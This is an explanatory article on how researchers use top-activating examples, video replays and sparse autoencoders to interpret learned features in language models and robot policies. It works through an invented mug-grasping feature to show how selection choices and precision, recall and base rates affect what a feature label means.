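# Top-activating examples and replays as evidence for what a learned feature does

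## Units, learned features and exemplars in models of sequences

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long chain of multiplications and additions, computing thousands or millions of intermediate numbers along the way. Training sets the weights in these sums. No engineer decides what each intermediate number should stand for, so researchers have to find out afterwards. A common way is to run the network on a large collection of inputs, pick out those that produce the highest values of one chosen number, and look for what they share. If the top images all show dog snouts, the number may be a dog-snout detector.

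In models of sequences, such as language models, game-playing agents and robot controllers, a *unit* is one number that the network computes at each step, such as the output of a neuron or one coordinate of a memory. Its *activation* is the value it takes on a given input at a given step. The top-activating examples for a unit are stretches of text, play or video, which researchers usually play back alongside a plot of the activation.

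### What a unit computes at each step

Recurrent networks make the role of time easiest to see. Such a network keeps a list of numbers, the hidden state, and updates it at every step. Karpathy, Johnson and Li (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, write the simplest version, for a single layer, as

$$h_t = \tanh\left( W \begin{pmatrix} x_t \\ h_{t-1} \end{pmatrix} \right)$$

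Here $x_t$ is the input at step $t$, $h_{t-1}$ is the hidden state one step earlier, $W$ is a table of learned weights, and tanh squashes each result into the range from −1 to 1. Every entry of $h_t$ is a unit. Since $h_{t-1}$ was computed from $h_{t-2}$, and so on back, a unit's activation can depend on everything the network has read so far. The blog post *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Karpathy, 2015) describes a tiny network that learns to spell "hello" one letter at a time. The correct next letter is "l" after the first "l" and "o" after the second. The input is the same in both cases, so the network has to carry forward information from earlier steps.

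The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, adds a memory cell with explicit controls:

$$c_t = f \odot c_{t-1} + i \odot g$$

The sign $\odot$ means multiplication entry by entry. The gate $f$ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much of the old value stays, while the gate $i$ sets how much of a new candidate value $g$ is added. A cell whose $f$ stays close to 1 can hold a value for a very long time.

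A transformer, the design behind today's language models, splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and holds one vector of numbers for each. In its attention layers, every position draws on the vectors at earlier positions, so the activation at one word can reflect a word several pages back. The relevant units are the coordinates of the *residual stream* and the neurons of the MLP layers. The residual stream is the running vector at each position, to which every layer adds its result. Each MLP neuron passes a weighted sum through a simple non-linear function.

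A policy is a network that chooses actions. If a game-playing policy is recurrent, its hidden state works as above. A *vision-language-action model* (VLA) is a robot policy that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy that receives the current camera frame and a fixed instruction at each step. Each of its layers produces one vector per position, where a position is a patch of the image, a word of the instruction or a part of the coming action. A single unit therefore has one activation per position at each step. A policy that receives only the current frame has no memory of earlier ones. Earlier events affect its units through the current scene, because the robot's previous movements have put the mug in the gripper or knocked it over.

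### Why single neurons mix unrelated meanings

Some neurons stand for one thing, but many are *polysemantic*, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a neuron that fires for the name of a city in one text, a date in another and a piece of program code in a third. The top examples for such a neuron are either a jumble or, worse, look consistent because they happen to show only one of its meanings.

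The leading explanation is *superposition*, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues worked out in small networks in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). They assume that a network represents a property of its input as a direction in the space of activations. If two properties are present with strengths $x_1$ and $x_2$, the layer holds $x_1 W_1 + x_2 W_2$, where $W_1$ and $W_2$ are their directions. A space of $n$ dimensions can hold at most $n$ directions that are all at right angles to each other, but the number that are *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with $n$. A network can use these to store far more properties than it has dimensions. Because these directions overlap slightly, the activation of one property also looks like a faint activation of others. This interference does little harm if each property is rarely present, because two seldom occur together.

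Elhage and colleagues trained a network to represent five properties of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the properties were often present, the network represented the two most important ones on separate axes and dropped the other three. When each property was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, spread out like the corners of a pentagon. Five directions cannot all line up with two axes, so a single coordinate of that network reflects a mixture of properties.

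How informative a single coordinate is also depends on the layer. Each MLP neuron has its own non-linear function, which gives some reason to expect properties to align with individual neurons. There is no such reason in the residual stream, because one could rotate its whole space, undo the rotation in the weights that follow, and have the same model with entirely different coordinates.

Superposition is well demonstrated in toy networks, but Elhage and colleagues called it "very unclear" what carries over to real ones. Neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition. Lecomte and colleagues (2024) proved that a network's random starting weights can produce polysemantic neurons even when there are more neurons than properties to represent, a result reported in the survey *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024). *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*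 (2022) likewise distinguishes superposition from polysemanticity and treats superposition as a possible cause of some polysemantic neurons. Whatever the cause of polysemanticity, the neuron may be the wrong unit to collect examples for.

### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

If a network stores properties as directions that are rarely active, one can try to recover the directions from recorded activations. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a small separate network that does this. In the version of Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, an encoder takes an activation vector $x$ from the language model and computes

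$$c = \mathrm{ReLU}(Mx + b)$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each row of $M$ is a direction $f_i$, and the entry $c_i$ measures how strongly that direction is present. There are more rows than $x$ has dimensions. A dictionary twice as large as the activation vector, for example, gives 1,024 directions for Pythia-70M, a small language model whose residual stream has 512 dimensions. The decoder then rebuilds the vector as a weighted sum of the directions:

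$$\hat{x} = M^{T}c = \sum_i c_i f_i$$

Training pushes down two quantities at once. The reconstruction loss measures how far the copy is from the original:

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2$$

The sparsity penalty charges for every direction in use, in proportion to its strength:

$$\alpha \lVert c \rVert_1 = \alpha \sum_i c_i$$

A larger $\alpha$ leaves fewer directions active on each input and makes the copy worse.

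A *learned feature* is a unit or a direction in the network's activations that a researcher treats as standing for something. The definition leaves open whether it actually does. In recent work, a learned feature is most often one entry of $c$, which researchers call a *latent*. Elhage and colleagues considered defining a feature as any function of the input, any property a human can understand, or any property to which a large enough network would reliably give its own neuron. They leaned towards the last definition but admitted that it was slightly circular. Neither of the two training terms measures meaning. The autoencoder has to rebuild vectors from few parts, and researchers have to observe whether a part corresponds to anything a person could name.

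On average, SAE features have been easier to explain than neurons, but some are explained poorly. Cunningham and colleagues had GPT-4 describe features from example texts, then had a language model predict activations on other texts from the description alone. SAE features scored higher than individual neurons, random directions and two standard statistical decompositions, though the advantage shrank in later layers and almost vanished in the last one. The first five features in one of their dictionaries scored between −0.11 and 0.57, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, reports that many SAE features are much closer to having a single meaning than neurons are, and that researchers have shown that some of them influence what the model does. Ahmed and colleagues fit autoencoders to robot policies because they hold that no single coordinate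 of a VLA layer has a meaning a human could name.

### A feature that seems to fire at grasps

An invented case can carry the rest of the vocabulary. A robot arm puts mugs on a shelf under the control of a VLA. A team records 400 *episodes*, each one complete run of the task from start to end, and trains an SAE on the policy's activations. One feature sits at zero on nearly every step. The team sorts all the steps by the feature's activation and keeps sixteen from the top. Each of these is an *exemplar*, a real input that serves as an example of what activates the feature, and since they are among the strongest in the dataset they are *top-activating* exemplars. (Other rules for choosing exemplars exist, and the choice affects what the viewer sees.)

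A still frame shows little of a movement, so for each exemplar the team plays a *replay*, a video of the three seconds around the peak. The *activation trace*, a curve of the feature's activation over the steps of the sequence, runs beneath the video. It stays flat while the arm travels, rises as the fingers close round the mug, and drops once the mug is in the air. *Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) contains real traces of SAE features during robot runs, used to see which features go with failure and which with success. In the invented example, all sixteen replays look alike, and someone writes down "grasping a mug" as the feature's *label*, a short description of it.

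Several other labels also fit. When the fingers close, the gripper also hides part of the mug from the camera, the arm has stopped, and the policy is about to lift. The feature might respond to any of these. Ahmed and colleagues distinguish state concepts, such as the bowl being in the gripper's grasp, from decision concepts, such as the gripper closing next. In a replay of a successful grasp, the two occur a fraction of a second apart.

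The team can also change the feature while the policy runs. *Ablation* sets it to zero, which in an SAE means subtracting $c_i f_i$ from the activation vector and leaving the rest unchanged. If the arm now reaches the mug and hovers with open fingers, the feature helped close them. If the robot grasps as before, the feature may be a by-product, or other features may have the same effect. *Steering* adds to the feature's activation or fixes it at a chosen value. If the fingers close on empty air whenever the team turns the feature up, the team has evidence that observation alone could not provide that the feature affects the policy's actions.

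Cunningham and colleagues report an ablation whose result agreed with the feature's exemplars. The SAE feature, from a language model, fired mainly on apostrophes, and removing it mostly lowered the model's score for "s" as the next token, as in "let's". But other features covered the apostrophes in "we'll" and "don't", so the label "apostrophe" was too broad.

### From the cat's visual cortex to coloured text

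The practice of looking for the stimulus that most excites a cell comes from neuroscience. In the 1950s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from single neurons in the visual cortex of cats while showing the animals spots of light and dark, but the neurons did not respond. *The life of the cortical column* recounts that in 1958 they slid a black dot into the ophthalmoscope and "the cell went off like a machine gun". The cell was responding to a thin line of shadow that the edge of the slide had swept across the retina, not to the dot. Using bars of light at different angles, Hubel and Wiesel then showed that most neurons in that area respond most strongly to lines of a particular orientation. The first strong exemplar had suggested the wrong cause, and they corrected the mistake by varying the stimulus systematically.

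Vision researchers applied the method to artificial networks, which they could test on far more images than they could show an animal. Girshick, Donahue and colleagues, in *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation* (2013), ranked about 10 million image regions by the activation of one unit and displayed the top ones, to let the unit "speak for itself". Others synthesised images instead, starting from random pixels and adjusting them step by step to raise the activation. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) surveys this work. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), collected the top images for random directions in a network trained on handwritten digits and found that they shared themes as easy to interpret as those for single units. A shared theme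 among a unit's top images was therefore weak evidence that the unit was more meaningful than a random direction.

Karpathy and colleagues brought the practice to sequences in 2015. They trained LSTMs to predict the next character in *War and Peace* and in the source code of the Linux kernel. They then printed passages of text with each character coloured by the value of one memory cell, from red at −1 to blue at +1, so that each replay also showed the cell's activation trace. One cell started high at each new line and fell with every character, like a counter of line length. Other cells switched on inside quotation marks or comments, or grew stronger with the depth of indentation in the code. Although the error signal reached back only 100 characters during training, the quotation cell tracked a quotation about 230 characters long.

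Karpathy and colleagues claimed only that interpretable cells exist in networks trained on real data, which to their knowledge nobody had shown before. Their paper does not give the share of cells they could interpret. Karpathy's blog post puts it at "about 5%" and says that a large portion of the cells did nothing interpretable. He also called many of his interpretations "slightly hand-wavy" because the network spreads its information over so many cells. The paper also shows that the LSTM predicted closing brackets and line breaks much better than a model given only the last 20 characters. This is good evidence that the network as a whole remembers such things, but it does not show that the coloured cells hold this memory, and Karpathy and colleagues did not switch any of them off to test that.

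Transformers have largely replaced LSTMs in language modelling, and SAE features have largely replaced memory cells in such displays. The form of the evidence has changed much less. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, complained that pictures of what a neuron prefers encourage viewers to assume that the picture is typical of the neuron's behaviour, that the neuron has a clearly bounded job, and that the whole network works the way the neuron does. None of these follows from the picture. Sixteen replays of a robot closing its fingers on a mug encourage the same assumptions, and an activation curve that rises at the right moment makes them more persuasive.

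## Choosing the exemplars and building the replays

A feature's *gallery*, the set of exemplars a viewer sees for it, depends on many choices. *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Hussein, Raval and colleagues, 2025) describes the common routine for language models, which is to collect the training examples on which the feature is active and then ask a language model for a label that fits them. To collect the examples, a team has to choose a dataset, record the activations, score each step or episode, rank the scores, remove near-duplicates, cut a window around each peak and draw the result. Any of these choices can lead the viewer to a different label.

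### The dataset and the recording

A gallery can only include examples from the dataset that was searched. If the team with the mug-shelving robot searches only successful demonstrations, a feature that responds to dropped mugs will have no good exemplars. The team will still get a top sixteen, but those examples will activate the feature only weakly.

The size of the dataset also matters for rare features. *SAE Interprets MoE* (2026) describes a search of 1.5 billion tokens, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) one of 2 million tokens of web text, and *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) one of about 500,000. A feature that fires once in a million tokens would fire about 1,500 times in 1.5 billion tokens, twice in 2 million and, more likely than not, never in 500,000. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) reports a small selection bias of this kind, because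 the choice of text collection determined which features the researchers could score. Larger searches take more compute, and Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *SAEVerbalizer* that a team has to repeat the whole search for every new SAE.

The team then runs the network over the dataset and stores the feature's value at every step. Language models often receive a special token at the start of each text, and many teams exclude it from the analysis. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) discards activations on that token for the Gemma models, whose SAEs had not trained on it. The benchmark SAEBench also ignores padding and end markers, according to *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025). Excluding these tokens is sensible, but it can hide what a feature does. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) describes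 a latent that recurs in SAEs for GPT-2 small, an early language model, and marks the first position of a text. A team that excluded the first position would have trouble discovering what this latent does.

Robot policies raise a further problem, because each camera frame produces many vectors, one per position. Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, averaged them into one vector per frame before fitting their SAE. They explain on their project page that they consider the time step the natural unit for robot data. Ahmed and colleagues object to the averaging and keep the positions apart. In an average, an object that fills one image patch among many contributes little, and the viewer cannot tell whether the feature responded to the image, the instruction or the coming action. A team that keeps the positions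 apart must still choose how to get one number per frame for ranking. Ahmed and colleagues' failure monitor counts a feature as on if it is active at any position.

### Scoring and ranking

Suppose the team records one feature in three episodes of 100 steps each. In episode A, the feature spikes once, to 9, as the fingers hit the rim of a mug. In episode B, it holds a value of 4 for 50 steps while the arm carries a mug across the table. In episode C, it reaches 6 for three steps during each of four failed grasps. The feature is zero on all other steps.

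The team could score each episode by its peak activation, $\max_t a_t$, where $a_t$ is the activation at step $t$, or by its mean activation over the episode's $T$ steps, $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t a_t$. The mean is $50 \times 4 / 100 = 2.0$ for episode B and $12 \times 6 / 100 = 0.72$ for episode C. The team could also ignore episodes and rank all 300 frames individually.

| Scoring rule | Episode A | Episode B | Episode C | Order in the gallery |
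|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak | 9 | 4 | 6 | A, C, B |
| Mean over the episode | 0.09 | 2.0 | 0.72 | B, C, A |
| Number of frames in the top ten | 1 | 0 | 9 | one frame from A, then nine from C |

The three rankings produce different galleries for the same feature. One starts with the collision in episode A, which may lead a viewer to label the feature "hard contact". Ranking by the mean puts a clip of a mug in transit first, which makes "carrying" look like the obvious label. Ranking by frame fills the gallery with failed grasps and leaves out episode B. The selection of nine frames from episode C is also partly arbitrary, because twelve frames tie at 6 and the sorting software has to drop three of them.

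The peak shows what drives the feature highest, but a single odd step can put an episode at the top. The mean favours features and episodes with long-lasting activity, and it depends on where the recording starts and stops. If the team trimmed episode A to the four steps around its spike, its mean would rise from 0.09 to 2.25, above episode B's, even though the feature itself had not changed.

Some SAEs produce only one value per document, so there is no peak to find. O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, fitted theirs to vectors that each summarise the abstract of a scientific paper, and ranked more than 420,000 abstracts. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) computes one activation for each passage of 128 tokens. It instructs the language model that writes the labels to name a topic, style or function of the passage, and forbids it to search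 for a trigger word. Labels written this way will be about topics and styles, but that is weak evidence that the network's features are too, since the instructions rule out most other labels in advance.

An LSTM memory cell that runs from −1 to 1 needs a gallery for its lowest values as well as its highest, because its sign is arbitrary. Carter, Ha and colleagues (2016) note in *Four Experiments in Handwriting with a Neural Network* that flipping a cell's sign along with the matching weights gives an equivalent network. The usual SAE latents don't need the second gallery because they never go below zero.

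### Near-duplicates

Frames a fraction of a second apart look almost the same, and web text contains the same licence notice many times over. Unless the team corrects for this, sixteen exemplars may cover only two or three events. *SAE Interprets MoE* reports that the contexts (stretches of text) around a feature's strongest activations are often highly similar. The language model writing the label then bases it on the literal wording they share. To counter this, the researchers showed the model the top five contexts plus five drawn at random from the feature's other activations.

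Another approach is to filter the list itself. SAEBench takes twelve peaks whose windows do not overlap, and *Beyond Token Scale* uses ten contexts from ten different documents for its final judgement. Swann and colleagues built a search index that returns ten different episodes as well as the strongest individual steps. In the worked example, keeping one clip per unbroken run of activity would give six clips, four of them from episode C, while keeping one clip per episode would give three.

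Filtering to one clip per episode can make a feature look more widespread than it is. Suppose a feature reaches an activation of 9 in one episode and never passes 0.3 in any other. A gallery with one clip from each of ten episodes would hide that difference unless the activation values appear next to the clips. It is safer to print the values and say how many candidates the filter removed.

Some teams sample at random from the ranked list, so the examples can vary between draws even when every rule is fixed. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* made five random draws of ten sequences from a feature's top 100. Each draw led to a separate explanation and score.

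### Cutting the window

Windows differ between studies. SAEBench shows 21 tokens, ten on either side of the centre. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features* uses 32 tokens, with the activating ones anywhere among them, and predicts that this will work poorly for features that are active over longer contexts. A 21-token window from the middle of the long quotation that Karpathy and colleagues' cell tracked would probably contain neither quotation mark.

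A window can also cut off the cause of an activation. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski et al., 2024) describes a feature that fires on the second occurrence of a token if "board" followed the first. For example, it fires on the next "black" in a text that has already mentioned a blackboard. If the window does not reach back to the earlier mention, the viewer sees the feature firing on seemingly unrelated words. Two latents in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* become more active towards the end or the beginning of the context. The viewer can see this only if each excerpt's position in the text is printed beside it.

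Exemplars also differ in how much text they show after the peak. The language models in these studies process text from left to right, so later words cannot have caused the activation. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* therefore keeps the target token and up to 32 tokens before it, and nothing after. This prevents the reader from attributing the activation to later words, but it also omits text that is useful when a feature helps to predict the next word.

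A video replay has to be long enough to show the feature switching on and off. If the mug robot runs at ten steps a second, a three-second replay covers 30 steps. In episode B, the feature holds its value for 50 steps, so a replay cut from the middle of that stretch would show a flat trace. The viewer would see the robot carrying the mug but couldn't tell when the feature became active.

### Text, boards, pen strokes and video

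For text, the basic display is still coloured characters or tokens, and most researchers now put them on a page called a dashboard. It lists the top contexts, usually with samples from lower ranges of activation, and often the words the feature makes more or less likely to come next. The lower samples can suggest a very different interpretation of the feature than the top contexts do. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* reports a latent whose top contexts were mostly repetitive sequences, such as lists of dates or chess moves, while a random sample of its activations looked unrelated.

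Dashboards vary in what else they offer. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) puts the activating token in square brackets and counts which tokens occur most often there. For one feature, the most common were "don" (24 times) and "doesn" (22), presumably the front halves of "don't" and "doesn't". A count like this is harder to misread than a handful of excerpts. Kissane and colleagues add a second copy of each text, in which colour marks the earlier tokens that contributed most to the activation. This helps with features like the "board" one, because the word a feature activates on is often not the word that matters.

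For a network that reads a board game move by move, a replay should include the moves leading up to the peak, with the activation at each one. The network may respond differently to the same position when the players reach it through a different sequence of moves. Players can take in a diagram of the peak position, with the last move marked, much faster than a list of moves, but the diagram omits the order of play.

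Carter and colleagues studied an LSTM with 500 memory cells that generates handwriting one short line segment at a time. A heatmap has a row for each cell and a column for each segment, and clicking on a row colours the strokes by that cell's activation. The rows looked disorderly at first, so the researchers reordered them to put cells with similar behaviour together. Groups then appeared. Some cells seemed sensitive to the direction and curve of the pen, others to its horizontal or vertical position, and one seemed to predict whether the pen was about to lift. Readers can also write something and watch all the cells respond. Carter and colleagues had reason to believe that cells work in groups, which a gallery of examples for a single cell cannot show. However, their interpretations are visual impressions, and they word them cautiously.

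Video replays combine camera images with one or more activation traces. A printed version shows only a few frames of the video. Swann and colleagues space theirs evenly through the episode, so a burst of three steps can easily fall between two frames. If the software stretches every trace vertically to fill its box, the plateau at 4 in episode B looks as high as the spike to 9 in episode A. A common vertical scale, set by the feature's maximum over the dataset, avoids this.

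Viewers should also check that a trace shows measured values. Ahmed and colleagues illustrate their method with frames from two real robot runs above rows of shading for six features. They state in the caption that the timing comes from the recordings and the shading is illustrative. That is acceptable for explaining a method, but without the caption a reader could easily mistake the shading for data.

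### A written protocol for rating features

Once the galleries exist, someone has to decide which features make sense, and Kissane and colleagues documented a good protocol for doing so. They fitted SAEs to the outputs of attention layers in several language models. For each SAE, two authors between them inspected 30 randomly chosen live features. They counted a feature as dead if it did not fire at least once in 100,000 inputs, and they excluded dead features from the percentages.

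For each feature, the rater saw the 20 strongest examples and a random sample of examples from lower activation ranges. The dashboard also showed the feature's approximate effect on the next token, the earlier tokens that contributed to each top example, and each attention head's share of that contribution. Raters called a feature interpretable only if they saw a clear pattern, for instance one that held in all 20 top examples and throughout the random ones.

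By this standard, an average of 80% of the live features in GPT-2 small were interpretable, with 97% in the best layers and 60% in the worst. Thirty features are a small sample, and the 95% confidence interval that Kissane and colleagues give for the layer with 60% runs from about 41% to 77%. The intervals account for sampling error but not for mistakes by the raters, which Kissane and colleagues expect in both directions. A rater may be overconfident about a feature that is polysemantic, or may miss an abstract pattern that is hard to spot on a dashboard.

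Percentages like these depend on whether dead features are counted. If half of a dictionary were dead, 80% of the live features would be only 40% of the whole. The raters were also judging their own method. *Beyond Token Scale* reduces this problem by not showing the judge the activation strengths or which method produced a feature. The judge also has to record which examples match the proposed concept and whether a rule about surface wording alone would explain them. Kissane and colleagues could have added both measures with little extra work.

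### Real inputs or synthetic ones

All these galleries consist of real inputs. The main alternative is to synthesise inputs by optimisation, as vision researchers do with images. One advantage is that the optimiser adds only what raises the activation, whereas a natural exemplar contains everything else that was present, including the stopped arm and the half-hidden mug. Optimisation can also find patterns missing from the dataset.

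The method works poorly on sequences. Words are discrete, so an optimiser can't change them gradually as it can the brightness of a pixel. It can adjust the vectors that represent words, but the result usually corresponds to no actual text, and swapping whole words one at a time means searching an enormous number of combinations. In robot video, each frame has to follow from the previous one and from the robot's own movement. An optimiser free to change every frame could produce a sequence that no robot would ever encounter and that a person would struggle to label. Natural exemplars are at least readable, and they show the kinds of input the network actually receives.

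Inputs written by hand are a useful compromise. Kissane and colleagues tested whether their "board" feature fired whenever the model predicted the word "board". They wrote a sentence about a student running her fingernails down a chalkboard and cut it off after "chalk", so that "board" was the obvious next word. The feature stayed off, but it fired when they mentioned a chalkboard earlier in the sentence. A search through existing text might eventually have found such a pair, but writing one is quicker.

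*SAEVerbalizer* describes new features without using input texts for each one. Meng and colleagues trained a language model to describe a feature in words when the feature's direction is added to the model's internal vectors. The method still depends on top-activating texts, because the training descriptions came from Neuronpedia, a website of SAE features whose labels are based on such texts. Meng and colleagues also scored the new descriptions by their agreement with Neuronpedia labels. Their main model reached 56% agreement on 1,000 features that had passed a strict filter for coherent examples and well-supported labels. They acknowledge that such agreement does not show that a description is correct.

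### Picking the features to display, and reporting the choice

A paper has room for only a few galleries out of thousands, and researchers are tempted to print the best ones. The clearest cases can show that interpretable features exist, but not how common they are. At Karpathy's rate of about 5% interpretable cells, a network with 500 cells would supply 25 good galleries, more than enough to fill a paper, while the other 475 cells remained unexplained.

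Researchers can choose which features to show in several honest ways. Kissane and colleagues published the dashboards for their random samples. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* evaluates the 100 features whose removal damaged the model most alongside 100 random active ones, so readers can see whether important features differ from ordinary ones. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* shows features from two groups, defined by how much they overlap with the features of an ordinary SAE. It leaves some features without an interpretation because the researchers could not offer one.

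*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) notes that choices made when generating explanations can influence the resulting scores. So that readers can take this into account, a report should state at least the dataset, the number of steps or episodes searched, the scoring rule, the treatment of duplicates, the window, and how its authors picked the displayed features. The number searched is easy to forget, but it matters because sixteen frames are the top 1.6% of 1,000 steps and the top 0.03% of 60,000.

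For the invented mug feature, all of this fits into a caption. The team would write that it searched 400 episodes (about 60,000 steps) of the policy's own runs, including failures. It would add that it ranked the episodes by the feature's peak and kept one clip from each, extending 1.5 seconds on either side of the peak. It would also state that it drew the traces on a common scale and picked the feature at random from all those that fired at least once.

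## From a shared pattern in the clips to a claim about the feature

Readers can learn from a good caption where the mug-shelving robot's clips came from, but not what the team means by labelling the feature "grasping a mug". People use labels like this to mean quite different things.

### Four meanings of one label

Saying that the feature is about grasping can mean that it fires only at grasps or that it fires at every grasp. The first is a claim about *precision*, the share of the feature's firings on which the robot is grasping something. The second is about *recall*, the share of grasps on which the feature fires. A feature that responds only to grasps of red mugs has perfect precision but low recall. One that fires whenever the gripper is near an object has high recall but poor precision.

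The label can also be a claim about strength, for example that the activation rises and falls with grip force. Karpathy and colleagues made this kind of claim about their line-length cell. A feature could fire at every grasp and at no other time but always take the same value, so that its strength would carry no information about the grip. Or the team may mean that the policy uses the feature to grasp, so that changing it would change what the fingers do. This claim about the feature's *causal role* does not follow from any of the others.

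Which meaning matters depends on the use. An engineer who wants an alarm to sound at each grasp needs the feature to have high precision and recall, whether or not the policy uses it. An engineer who hopes to prevent grasps by switching the feature off needs grasping to depend on the feature.

Some researchers now test these claims separately. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, read a label as the claim that a neuron activates on "all and only" the texts that refer to a concept. They test the neuron's causal role in a separate experiment, because a network can encode a concept without using it. *FADE* (2025) scores each description on clarity, responsiveness, purity and faithfulness, and *Semantic Regexes* (2025) explains how to compute these scores. Purity, which is close to precision, measures how well the description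 separates texts that activate the feature from texts that don't. Clarity measures whether texts that a language model writes from the description activate the feature more than random texts do. To measure faithfulness, which concerns causal role, researchers steer the feature and have a language model rate how well the resulting text matches the description. According to *FADE*, methods that rely on a single measure often give incomplete or misleading descriptions.

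### Counting firings and grasps

Suppose the team records another 100,000 steps, and a person marks every step on which the robot is grasping something, 5,000 in all. The feature fires (its activation is above zero) on 2,000 steps, and 900 of these are grasps. The team also makes a gallery of the 20 strongest peaks, and all 20 show grasps.

| | Grasp | No grasp | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature fires | 900 | 1,100 | 2,000 |
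| Feature silent | 4,100 | 93,900 | 98,000 |
| Total | 5,000 | 95,000 | 100,000 |

$$\text{precision} = \frac{900}{2{,}000} = 45\% \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{900}{5{,}000} = 18\%$$

The team needs to compare the 45% with the *base rate*, the share of all steps that are grasps, which is 5%. If the feature fired at random, about 100 of its 2,000 firings would fall on grasps. In fact 900 do, which is nine times as many, so the association seen in the gallery is real. But more than half of the firings happen at other times, and the feature does not fire on 82% of the grasping steps, so an engineer who relied on the label and used the feature as a grasp alarm would get mostly false alarms and miss most of the grasping.

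All 20 clips in the gallery can show grasps even though precision is only 45%, because the gallery contains the strongest firings, not a random sample. A random sample of 20 firings would include about nine grasps, and the chance that all 20 were grasps would be $0.45^{20}$, or about one in nine million. Precision also depends on the threshold. If the team counted only the 20 peaks in the gallery as firings, precision would be 100% and recall 0.4%.

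The base rate affects precision directly:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{recall} \times \text{base rate}}{\text{firing rate}} = \frac{0.18 \times 0.05}{0.02} = 0.45$$

The feature fires on 18% of grasping steps and about 1.2% of the others. If those rates stay the same but the team moves to recordings in which the robot grasps something on 20% of steps, precision rises to about 80%. In recordings with grasps on only 1% of steps, it falls to about 14%. Precision measured on demonstrations full of grasps is therefore a poor estimate of precision for a robot that spends most of its day travelling between shelves.

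Recall depends on whether the team counts steps or grasps. If every grasp lasts ten steps, the recordings contain 500 grasps. Recall per step is 18%, however the 900 correct firings are spread across those grasps. They could be two steps from each of 450 grasps, which would mean the feature detects 90% of grasps but switches off early. They could also be all ten steps of 90 grasps, which would mean it misses 82% of grasps entirely.

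Precision also depends on how a grasp is defined. Huang and colleagues point out that readers disagree about whether "between 2000 and 2003" includes 2000 and 2003, so a label often needs its own explanation. A grasp could begin when the fingers touch the mug or when they start to close. If 600 of the 1,100 apparently wrong firings came while the fingers were closing, counting that movement as part of the grasp would raise precision from 45% to 75%.

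Real labels can do just as badly. Huang and colleagues tested 300 labels that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older language model. The 300 came from the roughly 1,700 labels that best predicted their neurons' activations. On average, the neuron fired on 64% of test texts containing the labelled concept, and only 50% of the texts on which it fired contained the concept. One neuron labelled "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" and in a sentence about Philadelphia, but not on "Thursday".

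Huang and colleagues call the 64% figure precision and the 50% figure recall, because they treat the label as a prediction of when the neuron fires. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) uses the terms the same way. The terms are reversed here because the feature is the detector and the concept is what it detects.

### The argument from the clips, premise by premise

People rarely spell out how they get from a gallery to a label. For a property C, such as grasping, the reasoning runs roughly as follows:

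1. The top clips share property C.
2. C is rarer outside the top clips.
3. The top clips represent the feature's other firings.
4. No correlate of C, meaning something that tends to occur along with it, explains the pattern better.
5. Later computation in the network uses the feature.

From these, the viewer concludes that the feature is about C. But even if all five premises are true, the feature may be silent at most grasps. The premises concern the feature's firings, whereas recall also depends on the grasps at which nothing fires, and a search for high activations never returns those. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) reports eight features with interpretability scores above 0.9 and a sensitivity of 0, which means that they did not fire on new texts written to resemble their exemplars. (For three of the eight, the test itself may be at fault, because the new passages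 opened with the very words that were supposed to activate the feature.)

Adding a few random examples doesn't reliably expose this problem. GPT-4's labels had been scored on ten excerpts per neuron, five with top activations and five chosen at random. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that fires only on "2000" but is labeled "the years 2000 and 2001". The mistake shows up only if one of the five random excerpts contains "2001". If one text in a thousand does, the chance is about 0.5%, so the wrong label would nearly always get a perfect score.

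The premises don't establish a claim about strength either. If the twenty peaks all lie between 8.4 and 9, the viewer can't tell whether a firm grip produces a higher activation than a loose one. Finding out would take clips from the whole range of activations and a measurement of the grip.

A gallery provides direct evidence of whether its clips share a property, and the main risk is the viewer's judgment. Any twenty clips of the same robot have many things in common, and a vague enough label will fit almost any set. Leavitt and Morcos warn that visual inspection can work like a Rorschach test, in which researchers find what they already believed. The best protection is to make the viewer commit to a specific property. Meng and colleagues prompt a language model to grade features from 1 to 5, with a 5 only when nearly all the marked passages express the same clear local property. They also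 instruct it to be wary of explanations such as "things" or "important words". This is a sensible filter for bad labels, but a feature can get a 5 without any check on how common the shared property is outside its examples.

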